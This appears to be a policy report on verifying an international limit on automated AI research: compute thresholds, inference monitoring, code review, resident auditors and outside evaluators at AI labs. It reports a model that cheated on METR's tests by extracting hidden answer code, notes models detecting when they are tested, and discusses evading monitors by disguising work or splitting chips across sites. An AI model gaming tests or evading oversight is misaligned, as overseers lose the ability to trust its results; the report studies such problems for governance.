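The Attack Surface, a newsletter that interviewed people in companies and universities, found more scepticism in the universities. Some interviewees said this was because researchers who believe in the technology tend to join companies. Company staff may therefore be biased, but they also see unpublished results that academics don't. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, thinks recursive self-improvement has become plausible but argues that we lack a clear framework for predicting how it would turn out.

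Nobody has publicly demonstrated a sustained loop, as the sceptics say, and those who want limits mostly don't claim otherwise. In July 2026 more than 1,200 AI workers asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted the tools ready in advance and did not call for an immediate pause, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development*.

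The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, went further in its 28 September response to a joint statement by heads of state. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) says countries should press companies to limit the use of recursive self-improvement immediately, until research has made it safe, and cites the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, as urging the same. He also asks governments to invest in hardware that could verify compliance with a future agreement that includes the United States and China, and not to shield AI companies from liability.

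The statement does not define what companies should limit. The table shows how much depends on the definition.

| Where the limit begins | Who had crossed it by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI contributes to improving AI | Every large developer |
| Level three of the five-level scale | Even a robotics project whose AI model never changes |
| AI leads a task under supervision (AL4) | Anthropic, for 26% of its AI research and development by its own count |
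| Progress accelerates without more staff or chips | Probably nobody, on Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate |
| AI does all the work without people (AL5) | No known laboratory |

A limit at either of the last two levels would be easy to agree to now, because no company would have to change anything. But it would give little warning, since a laboratory could cross it between two inspections. A limit at AL4 would affect work being done today, so companies would resist it and have an incentive to describe their agents as "collaborating". A ceiling on the share of work at AL4, reported from the same records each month, might be a reasonable compromise, though nobody knows what share would be dangerous.

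### Monitoring models instead of researchers

Scher lists several checks that apply to AI systems rather than their users. One is to monitor inference with automated classifiers, which would read a model's instructions, tool use and answers and flag signs of prohibited research. AI companies already screen for other forbidden uses, and Anthropic's figures suggest that a laboratory can screen a very large number of agents. Scher expects it to be fairly easy to add AI research to the list of forbidden uses and much harder to prove to outsiders that the monitoring covers everything. Users may also disguise their work, and even honest work is hard to classify, because an agent that debugs training code for a hospital's image model does much the same things as one that works on a frontier model.

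Another check would let monitored chips run only approved models. Scher also considers a list of forbidden models, but a list of permitted ones is favoured because it is difficult to rule out that a model can do AI research. A developer might get a model onto the list by filtering its training data, removing some of its knowledge after training or training it to refuse AI research. None of these methods is robust yet. The chip would also have to prove which model it was running. The closest precedent is the software locks on films and music, which have a poor record.

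Both the approved list and any limit on new models depend on testing for research ability. Scher suggests, as an example, limiting computer code to 5% of a model's training data and requiring the trained model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. Such a model would be bad at programming, which is one of the main things customers pay for.

A test can show that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Better scaffolding or extra training may bring out abilities the testers missed, and models are getting better at detecting when they are being tested. Tests that a computer can score automatically cover engineering tasks but not judgement, which is what most needs measuring. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI systems reproduced about 20% of the published results in one such test in 2024 and achieved near-perfect scores fifteen months later, but acknowledges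 that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development. Kirgis and colleagues use a method that comes closer, but each test needs an unpublished paper, a week of computing and days of an expert's time. An inspectorate could do this for a few frontier models a year, but not for every version a company produces.

### When capable models are public

All these checks depend on a model running on monitored chips or belonging to a company that answers to inspectors. An open-weight model on a private machine may meet neither condition. Its owner can run it without a classifier and can retrain it, which may undo a refusal or restore knowledge that the developer removed. An approved list does not restrict a chip that does not check it. If a test reveals research ability only after the weights are published, it is too late to withhold them.

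Running a model takes relatively few chips, so Scher thinks inference monitoring would give high confidence only if it covered virtually all the relevant clusters. He considers secret data centres the most difficult challenge for any research ban. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, a secret programme will no longer need skilled people, only computing power.

Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people worldwide have skills relevant to frontier AI research. An intelligence service can watch for such people changing jobs or disappearing from public view, but it cannot track copies of a model this way. A successful limit on automated research would therefore help preserve the other ways of detecting cheating.

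A limit on research done by AI systems would have to come early, because if research ability spreads as other abilities have, an open model might match the best closed one within about four months. Tests by Kirgis and colleagues suggest that the models of mid-2026 were not yet good enough to replace a research team, so public models of that generation would probably help a secret programme mainly with engineering. Governments could try to keep better models from spreading by restricting the release of weights and requiring stronger security at AI companies, although Scher doubts that company security would stop a well-resourced state. Restricting releases would heavily affect Chinese companies, which publish many of the strongest open models, so the Chinese government would want something in return.

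Even with capable models publicly available, the checks would keep large numbers of agents off the largest clusters. Someone cheating with a few chips could not run 30,000 agents, and any agents they did run would have to share those chips with their experiments. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a shortage of computing power for experiments is one of the better reasons to doubt that automated research will accelerate by itself. If they are right, chip controls would slow AI researchers as well as human ones.

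### Whether machines are easier to monitor than people

Scher notes that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer moral and legal objections than monitoring people. This seems right inside a large laboratory, where an inspector could log everything a research agent does without learning about anybody's family or politics. Officials in occupied Germany, by contrast, kept a personal form on each scientist. Monitoring agents also avoids the objection that recording researchers' work has a chilling effect on their thinking.

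An AI agent's transcript includes its supervisor's instructions, so a complete record of a laboratory's agents is also a fairly good record of its staff. Outside the laboratories, inference monitoring would mean reading what ordinary people write to chatbots, including medical questions and legal problems. Automated screening that passes on only suspicious cases would reduce the intrusion, but at the rate at which Anthropic's monitor blocks its agents, a service handling a billion requests a day would still produce about 21,000 alerts daily. Many of these would concern people doing nothing wrong.

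A limit on agents also restricts the people who use them. A university group without its own engineers may depend on agents to run its experiments, while a large company can hire staff to do that work. The same limit would therefore hurt the university group more.

The advantage disappears on private computers. To find an open-weight model doing prohibited research there, the authorities would have to search the computers or monitor their owner, and both raise the objections that monitoring machines was supposed to avoid. The case for watching agents closely is therefore strongest in declared laboratories, but a secret programme would run its agents elsewhere.

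## Estimating how much computing prohibited experiments require

People and AI agents both have to test their ideas, which in machine learning usually means training a model. Inspectors who already count chips to enforce a limit on training would also notice much of the prohibited research if these tests need large clusters, but very little of it if a few chips are enough.

### What 36 innovations cost

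*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) is the first attempt to measure this. Peter Barnett works at MIRI and co-wrote Scher and colleagues' draft agreement. He catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3, which were among the best open models of their time and were unusually well documented. He also went back through the models they were based on. He excluded methods that the developers had not used, even if other researchers cited them often.

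Barnett read the original paper for each innovation and, where it gave enough detail, estimated both the total FLOP used to train all the models in the paper, including those trained only for comparison, and the combined speed of the chips. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations, mostly because they are faster ways of doing the same calculation. Checking that the answer is unchanged doesn't require training a whole model, but it may need hundreds of chips for a short time, so the total FLOP can be small even when the combined speed is high.

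Barnett found that about half of the innovations would still have been possible if nobody could use more computing than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or if nobody could use more than eight H100s. His table puts 18 of the 36 innovations below 10²¹ FLOP. The experiments in the Transformer paper used 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, which a single H100 could do in a little over a day. Barnett concludes that limits on computing are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically unless they are combined with other measures.

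The figure for eight H100s is the less reliable of the two. Barnett could establish the hardware for only 23 innovations, 13 of which needed fewer than eight H100s. Depending on the hardware used for the rest, the true share could be anywhere from 36% to 72%. The lower end seems more likely because the missing cases include ten of the twelve innovations that used the most operations.

The figure of one half covers a decade in which the requirements kept rising. Among innovations that used more than negligible FLOP, the number of operations grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38). Hardware capacity grew by a factor of 2.14 a year. Computing per dollar improved by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so researchers were using more expensive equipment as well as better chips. All eight innovations dated 2024 used more than 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, and seven of them used more than 6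 × 10²². If the trends continue, the median innovation of 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP.

### What the catalogue leaves out

The catalogue records how much computing researchers used, which may be far more than they needed. Meta and DeepSeek had large clusters and little reason to limit the computing used in a test. A team with sixteen chips would train smaller models and abandon bad ideas sooner.

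On the other hand, the catalogue contains only successes. Papers rarely report the failed experiments that came before, or the later work that showed a method still helped in a bigger model. Barnett also doesn't count the earlier research that each innovation built on. Including all this work would raise the compute estimates, but perhaps not by enough to matter for the half of the innovations that needed the least compute. If ten failures of equal size preceded a success at 10²¹ FLOP, all eleven experiments would take sixteen H100s about three weeks.

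Unpublished work is a bigger gap, because nobody outside Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic can say whether their secret methods took more computing to develop than published ones. Barnett also left out post-training, where much recent progress has occurred. He suspects that post-training research has needed less computing, but thinks this may change as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. MIRI presents Barnett's paper as initial work, which seems right for a sample of 36 drawn from two families of models.

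### Ideas that pay only at scale

Barnett counts each innovation once, whether it cut training compute by a few per cent or fiftyfold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, estimates how much each innovation contributed. It allows each contribution to vary with the size of the training run instead of assuming a fixed factor.

Researchers began with a small Transformer and replaced one component at a time, such as the optimiser or the way the network keeps track of word order. They then measured how much computing each version needed to reach the same error. Most components improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2. The gains also overlapped, so together they made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, not the 21.7 times that multiplying the separate gains would predict.

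Next they trained whole families of models, with between about 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. One family was a modern Transformer, one was a Transformer with four components returned to early versions, and one was an LSTM. In each family the error followed a power law in the computing used, *C*:

*error above the floor* ∝ *C*⁻ᵃ

The floor is the error that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent *a* was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the early one and 0.067 for the LSTM. The refinements since 2017 therefore help by roughly the same factor at every size. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, however, roughly doubles each time computing increases tenfold.

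The other change that depends on scale is a rule for dividing computing between a larger model and more data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in computing to enlarge the model. In 2022 the Chinchilla study found that model and data should grow together. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit of this correction from published formulas instead of testing it.

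The paper extrapolates its results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, its figure for a typical notable model of 2023. At that amount of computing, the two changes account for 88% of the total 3,360-fold gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. In the paper's first version, the share was 91% at 2 × 10²³ FLOP, according to *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum.

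The share of the total that comes from the two changes is more reliable than the total itself. If the estimated gap between the exponents is off by a quarter, the total could be as low as 485 or as high as 35,860, but the two changes would still make up most of it. The experiments did not test improvements in data, and the study covers only the period up to 2023, before reinforcement learning became as important as it is now.

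### Why such ideas need large tests

A method whose benefit grows with scale may look useless in a small experiment. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a Transformer needs. Its inventor tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, so its value became clear only as models grew.

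Small tests can also make a bad idea look good. Kaplan's rule was wrong partly because it was based on models that were too small. Researchers therefore have to run larger tests to learn which ideas to trust, and larger tests are easier to detect.

Josephson and his colleagues at the University of Chicago looked for the same pattern in a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) reports that improvements which work at any scale together made the model up to 3.5 times as efficient. Josephson compares this with gains of 10 to 50 times or more from methods that need scale, and guesses that these methods account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain. Nearly all the scale-dependent methods he could find were the Transformer or its derivatives, so he is generalising from very few inventions.

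Tom Davidson, who studies whether AI could rapidly accelerate its own development, objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. He points out that progress did not slow as frontier training runs became rarer. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, enough to reveal many effects of scale. Both may be right about today's laboratories, but a cluster of a hundred H100s is well above the size at which Scher and colleagues want inspectors to start monitoring. On Josephson's account, a secret team kept to sixteen chips would therefore miss some of the best ideas.

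Barnett's catalogue gives a reason to doubt this. The Transformer, which accounts for 72% of the gain measured by Gundlach and colleagues, was one of the innovations that took the least computing to develop. Its advantage grows with scale, but it was already clearly better than an LSTM in small models. The Chinchilla study used 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, about 2,600 times as much as the Transformer paper, and contributed far less. A limit on computing might have caught the Chinchilla study, but it would have missed the Transformer.

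Gundlach and colleagues also did their final experiments in three days on eight V100s, older Nvidia chips that together are about as fast as one H100. A patient researcher can therefore train a series of small models and see that one design improves faster than another. But Gundlach and colleagues already knew which design had won, which helped. Somebody choosing among a hundred new ideas would have to train such a series for each, and would still be unsure whether the results extrapolated to a large model.

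### Whether computing limits the pace of research

A team with few chips might compensate with more or better researchers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how far this is possible. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries in that period, and they infer the elasticity of substitution, σ, from how much the companies increased their computing per employee in response. If σ is above 1, talent can largely make up for scarce computing, but if it is below 1, additional researchers soon lack the computing to test their ideas.

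Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of their model. When they measured computing in operations, the elasticity of substitution (σ) was 2.58, so labour and computing were good substitutes. When they measured it by the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which falls as frontier models grow, σ was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless they can also run extra experiments.

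We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company spent a third as much on it as on training, a ratio they took from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant, and it could badly distort the second result. It also fits poorly with Epoch AI's account, in which experiments use most of a laboratory's computing.

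Work published in 2026 has not resolved the dispute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on a computing bottleneck mixed, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves the question to future research.

Computing may be scarce today mainly in relation to a frontier that keeps moving, and a treaty could stop that movement. If the parties capped training at 10²⁴ FLOP, as Scher and colleagues propose, the frontier for new models would stay far below today's. An experiment a thousandth the size of a frontier run, which Whitfill and Wu use as an illustration, would then take 10²¹ FLOP, or a few days on eight H100s. Even if computing does hold research back now, a small cluster would be more useful to a cheat under the treaty than it is to a start-up today.

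### What sixteen chips can do

The time an experiment takes depends on its size *C*, the number of chips *n* and the utilisation *u*, which is the fraction of the chips' maximum speed that the software achieves:

*time in seconds* = *C* / (*n* × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × *u*)

The number in the middle is the speed of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. The table assumes 40% utilisation.

| Work | FLOP | Eight H100s | Sixteen H100s |
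|---|---|---|---|
| All experiments in the Transformer paper | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 3.5 hours | Under 2 hours |
| Level that half of Barnett's catalogue stays below | 10²¹ | 3.7 days | 1.8 days |
| Draft agreement's threshold for reporting a training run | 10²² | 37 days | 18 days |
| Chinchilla experiments | 1.05 × 10²³ | 1.1 years | 6 months |
| Largest entry in Barnett's catalogue | 3.85 × 10²³ | 3.9 years | 1.9 years |
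| Draft agreement's ceiling on training | 10²⁴ | 10 years | 5 years |

Scher and colleagues' draft leaves clusters of up to sixteen H100-equivalents unmonitored. They calculate that a cluster of sixteen would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. Their times are shorter because they assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the speed. They call these assumptions realistic but optimistic. A drafter should probably use them, since a determined cheat would optimise the software.

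The sixteen-chip threshold was mainly meant to make prohibited training runs impractical outside monitored sites. It does this fairly well, since training one model on that many chips would take two to five years. It also spares ordinary people, since sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. But it leaves room for a great deal of research. Of the 23 innovations whose hardware Barnett knew, 15 needed no more than sixteen H100s.

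Scher and colleagues suggest that the threshold might have to fall to eight chips. That would double the times in the table but bring only two more of the 23 innovations under monitoring. It would also be harder to enforce. They think a cluster of 10,000 chips is probably easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100. Scher describes a cluster of fewer than eight as "effectively undetectable" because he knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters.

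Research is also easier to divide than training. The chips in a large training run have to exchange results constantly, so they normally need fast connections. Separate experiments need no connection to each other, so a government could put sixteen chips in each of twenty buildings and test twenty ideas at once. The draft forbids splitting up chips to avoid monitoring, but each building on its own would look lawful. A limit of sixteen chips per site therefore constrains a research programme much less than a training run.

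The two training thresholds would add little. None of the 36 innovations reached 10²⁴ FLOP, and 24 stayed below 10²². The figures for the other 12 are totals for all the models in a paper, so some individual runs may have been below the reporting threshold.

### What a computing limit would expose

Developing methods for training one model across a large cluster would be the easiest research to notice. All eight innovations that needed more than sixteen H100s concern dividing a model among chips or fitting a larger one into memory, and the most demanding used the equivalent of about 485 H100s. Five of the eight took negligible FLOP, so inspectors would have to monitor who uses a cluster, even briefly, as well as the total operations. The draft agreement also restricts methods for training across scattered sites, but Barnett left estimating the computing needed to develop them to future work.

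A limit on computing would also expose studies of how to divide computing between model size and the amount of training data, as well as final tests of new designs in large models. It would expose much of the search for ideas that work only at scale, provided that researchers could not spread that search over many small clusters.

The prohibition would not cover new optimisers, ways of splitting text into pieces, faster attention methods or most small changes to the network. Each of these has usually improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2, and the ones that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave less than a factor of 10 in total. A state that allowed them would accept slow progress and a small chance that one of these small-scale experiments would produce an advance as large as the Transformer.

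Nobody has compiled a catalogue like Barnett's for work on reinforcement learning and inference. Josephson notes that post-training research often involves many experiments on smaller models, which small separate clusters can run. Other approaches to AI might need even less computing. Scher and colleagues expect that methods outside deep learning would probably use far fewer chips, and concede that the agreement would not hold if one succeeded.

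Barnett thinks a strict limit could also push researchers to pursue innovations that take little computing to develop and are most useful for models that need little computing to train. Inspectors counting chips would be least likely to find these innovations.

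## Checking laboratories that declare themselves

To detect experiments that need only a few chips, inspectors have to examine the research itself, which is easiest in a laboratory that has agreed to let them in. These declared laboratories would probably include companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which could keep running existing models for customers but would still have the skills and equipment to do prohibited research.

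In June 2026, Scher catalogued 28 ways to check compliance with a research ban. Eight are meant for secret projects, twelve for declared organisations and five for declared chips, and the other three are meant to keep dangerous models and methods from spreading. He notes that five of the 28, such as teaching researchers the rules, are not verification in the usual sense. The catalogue is a conceptual survey. Scher ranked the mechanisms within each group by an informal judgement of costs and benefits, and nobody has tried them together on a real ban.

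A hypothetical example shows how the checks might work together. A company that used to build frontier models wants to develop a new optimiser for weather forecasting. The optimiser might also train language models faster, so officials class the project as controlled research, which the company may do under monitoring.

### Registering the plan

Before starting, the company sends the inspectors a research plan. Scher doesn't specify a form, but the plan would presumably cover the question, methods, staff and computing, much as the Control Council's form did in occupied Germany. The inspectors might approve the project on condition that nobody tests the optimiser on text. They would keep the plan from other laboratories, since competitors could learn from it what the company is working on.

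Registration mainly prevents accidental violations, because a company that meant to cheat would submit a harmless plan. It also helps a little against cheating, because a company with a written ruling would find it harder to plead a misunderstanding. If a prohibited experiment took place after the ruling, either officials misclassified the plan or somebody bypassed the process. The breach would be doing work that the company never registered, or that clearly departs from what it registered.

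Registration still requires officials to predict what a project will lead to, and research plans change. If the weather team changed direction twice a week for six months and waited two days for approval each time, it would lose about a hundred working days. Scher thinks automation could make the process much faster than the American reviews of clinical trials and research on human subjects. That seems likely for routine changes, but a person would still have to review borderline cases.

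### Reading code and experiment logs

Scher ranks AI-assisted code review first among the checks on declared organisations. An AI system would read the company's code, experiment logs and research documents and report only possible violations to the inspectors, who might learn that a file implements a new training algorithm but would not see the file. In the weather project, the system should raise an alert if the optimiser appears in code for training a language model. An engineer may have copied the file by mistake, so somebody would have to look at what the company did with it to establish a breach.

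Programmers already use similar tools to find bugs and security flaws. Treaty inspectors would also need to know that each review covered all the code, which is hard to prove from outside. The reviewing system must also resist attempts to trick it and must not sabotage the inspection.

Even an honest and fairly accurate reviewer would produce many false alarms. Suppose a laboratory makes 20,000 code changes a week, ten of which belong to a prohibited project. A reviewer that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of lawful changes would raise about 209 alerts, only nine of them correct. These rates are invented, and Scher gives no measured ones. The reviewer would have ten chances to notice the project, but a disguise that hides one change will probably hide the others too.

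The company would also worry about letting a system approved by a foreign government read its code. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses trusted execution environments as a possible safeguard when testing AI models. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that could be set to run only software both sides have approved, without showing either side the other's sensitive data. Nvidia offers a version called Confidential Computing on its AI chips. Code review could use the same protection, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state.

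### Auditors who work in the building

A full-time auditor can notice things that are not in the code, such as a weather team hiring several language-model specialists. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. *Article IX*, the verification clause of the book's treaty, would let the treaty's inspectorate place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research and in projects that are hard to distinguish from restricted research. An auditor who found prohibited work could report a breach, and a treaty would probably have to treat obstructing the auditor as a breach too.

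Scher also considers software that monitors researchers' work devices, with inspectors overseeing it. He puts secure workplaces that ban personal devices at the bottom of his list for declared organisations. These workplaces would make evasion harder, but many researchers would hate working there.

The nearest existing arrangement began at Anthropic in October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a six-person team from METR, which tests AI models, had started to receive employee-like access. The team has desks, company computers and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require redactions in a few categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

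This access may exclude much of what an inspector of algorithmic research would need to see. According to Infobae, staff are not allowed to share details of model architecture with the team. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports the same restriction and says Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies. It adds that Anthropic generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* instead says that Anthropic may redact architecture details from METR's publications. If Infobae and Clubic are right, METR's team can study the company's risks but would struggle to tell whether a new model uses a new architecture.

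An earlier METR project at Anthropic, which the company says was separate, shows what outsiders with good access can find. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR examined internal data and interviewed staff to learn whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

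Other people can't easily check these conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up could give others a "roadmap" for going faster.

He has a point, and it applies even more strongly to a treaty. An auditor who finds a forbidden training method faces the same problem as a researcher who reports an accidental discovery, since a full description would give the method to Washington and Beijing. If the auditor sends only a verdict, the accused government can dismiss it and the other government has to trust the auditor's judgement. *Article IX* calls for reports that keep as much sensitive information confidential as possible, which leaves inspectors to decide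 how much to disclose.

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors for work narrower than treaty inspection. Under the terms quoted in thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI promises access to source code and training data where an assessment needs them. But Apollo Research, one of the four, may not publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Thezvi objects that the assessors cannot read the company's internal messages and that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. A treaty inspector would have to do that kind of checking every day.

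Payment is another difficulty. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture directly for its work as an evaluator, and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. A treaty body with its own budget could avoid this conflict of interest, but its auditors might still be loyal to the governments that sent them.

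### Records, signatures and publication

Keeping records for later inspection is easier to introduce than resident auditors, and Scher expects laboratories to accept it more readily, but it provides weaker evidence. The weather team would keep its meeting notes, code changes and logs of computing use, and hand over selected ones on request. Inspectors could compare these records with each other and with the finished forecasting model. Missing or altered records would count as a breach even if nobody could show what they had contained.

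A laboratory could keep most of its records private by filing a cryptographic fingerprint of each. The fingerprint is a short number computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a different number. If inspectors later ask for the file, they can check that the laboratory hasn't altered it since, but they can't tell from the fingerprints whether the laboratory recorded everything. Scher mentions a signed ledger of software code that would work similarly.

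Scher also suggests that five or more employees from different divisions periodically sign a statement that no restricted research is under way or planned. American law already requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' accounts, with criminal penalties for false statements. Collecting signatures takes few resources, but Scher thinks it would do little against a highly competent adversary. It might still help in a company, because a manager hiding a project would have to deceive the signers or persuade them to risk prison.

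If the optimiser works, the weather team will want to publish it. The company would first submit the paper to the inspectors, who would check whether it contained restricted research, perhaps with an automated classifier. Publishing without submitting the paper, or after a refusal, would be a breach. Many computer scientists put their code online as they work, so controlled projects would also need a review before any code was posted. This leaves open whether a democratic government could lawfully impose such reviews.

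A refusal at this stage prevents the method from spreading, but the team still knows it. A mistaken refusal also denies everyone a better weather forecast. The inspectors would have to give a reason that the company could contest, without revealing too much about where they expect the next breakthrough.

### Looking for unfamiliar methods in a large run

The company now wants to train its final forecasting model with 5 × 10²² FLOP. In Scher and colleagues' draft, a run of this size needs approval in advance. The company submits all its training code, and the inspectors check that each method is either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. They already know about the optimiser from the registered plan. If they found another unfamiliar method that would help train general-purpose models, they would ask where it came from. Using it without approval would breach the rules for large runs.

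Scher singles out this check as especially valuable, and it is probably the strongest idea in the catalogue. A state may be able to hide the small cluster where its scientists discover a method, but it will want to use the method on a large cluster, and under most plausible agreements inspectors would be monitoring the largest data centres.

Suppose a hidden team finds a method that makes training four times as efficient. With sixteen H100s at 40% utilisation, the team can do about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, equivalent to 8 × 10²³ with the new method. A declared cluster of 10,000 H100s could reach the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days. With the new method, that run would be equivalent to 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly what Scher and colleagues estimate DeepSeek used to train R1. The gap would be wider for a method that, like the Transformer, works better at larger scale.

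Inspecting large clusters therefore denies a cheating state most of the benefit of forbidden methods, so states have less reason to look for them. But a government that planned to leave the agreement could still collect several methods in secret and use them on its large clusters the day after it withdrew.

The inspectors also need to know which methods existed before the agreement. Leading laboratories have unpublished methods, and inspectors who have never seen them cannot tell an old secret from a new discovery. The laboratories would have to disclose their methods at the start, which they would strongly resist, or file cryptographic fingerprints of the relevant documents and reveal the documents only when challenged. The second option protects more secrets, but a laboratory could claim that a vague old note already described a new idea.

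A training run that uses only familiar algorithms might still benefit from data that the laboratory selected or generated in a new way. Scher therefore lists a separate review of training data, but says that reliably verifying which data a developer used will require more research. The parties would also have to agree on which improvements in data to forbid.

Finally, the inspectors have to know that the code they read is the code that ran. Scher and Thiergart suggest repeating parts of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, to see whether the results match. They call such a data centre "a tall order". They also describe secure processors that would sit beside the AI chips, save snapshots of the chips' memory and let inspectors compare these with the declared work. Simpler measurements, such as power use and memory traffic, may help distinguish training a model from running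 one, but they are unlikely to reveal which optimiser a developer is using.

### When a model is better than expected

Inspectors can also test the models a laboratory produces. If an agreement freezes computing and research, new models should stop getting better, so an unexpected rise in their scores suggests that the other checks missed something. Inspectors would need access to the models but not necessarily to the methods behind them, which makes this approach useful where a government refuses closer inspection.

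A higher score may come from a prohibited algorithm, but it may also come from permitted data, better scaffolding or training exercises that resembled the test. Scher therefore concludes that a test result can only indicate that further investigation is needed.

Sometimes even the size of the improvement is unclear. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate the length of software task it could complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours if it counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. If a treaty treated a score of 24 hours as a violation, the verdict would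 depend on how the inspectors handled cheating.

METR's work at Anthropic shows how hard it is to find out why AI progress has sped up, even after eleven weeks with a company's internal data and staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training computing was not the reason. It guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI in the research, but called that figure very uncertain. Most treaty inspectors would probably have less access than METR did.

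Low test scores would not prove compliance, and a laboratory may not hand over its best model. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure test results are informative outside the settings tested. Trusted execution environments could help confirm that the model under test is the one the laboratory trained or deployed, but they would not improve the test itself.

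A sensible rule would make a surprising result grounds for requesting records and checking the code again, and would treat refusal to cooperate as the breach. If an unexplained score were itself a breach, laboratories would be penalized because nobody fully understands why models improve.

### What exists, and what inspection would cost

Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that most of the mechanisms they examined needed years of research and development. In 2026, Scher still thought significant work was needed before chip use could be verified. The table separates what people already do from what a treaty would require.

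| Check | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Registration, records and signed statements | Similar rules in medicine, accounting and chemical disarmament | Clear definitions of restricted research |
| Resident auditors | Nuclear inspectors and voluntary arrangements at AI companies | Guaranteed access to methods, and independence |
| AI-assisted code review | Tools that find bugs and security flaws | Proof of full coverage, and resistance to deception |
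| Trusted execution environments | Commercial versions on Nvidia chips | Security against a determined state |
| Repeating declared training | The basic procedure | A data centre that both sides trust |
| Secure processors beside AI chips | Designs | One version might take under two years to design and test, on the 2024 estimate |
| Limits on data links between groups of chips | Technology that needs minor changes | Physical access and monitoring |

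The data-link limits would let a group of chips run finished language models efficiently but prevent it from joining a large training run. An inspector could apply them without reading any code. They would not reveal small experiments inside the group, so the other checks would still be needed alongside them.

Scher and Thiergart say that more physical access can often make up for missing technology. An agreement could therefore begin with inspectors in the data centres and replace some of them with devices later. Inspections would then be most intrusive in the early years, when governments trusted each other least. Scher and colleagues admit that verification could leak sensitive information. A laboratory that also worked for its country's armed forces might have to move that work to a separate site, and inspectors would then want to visit that site too.

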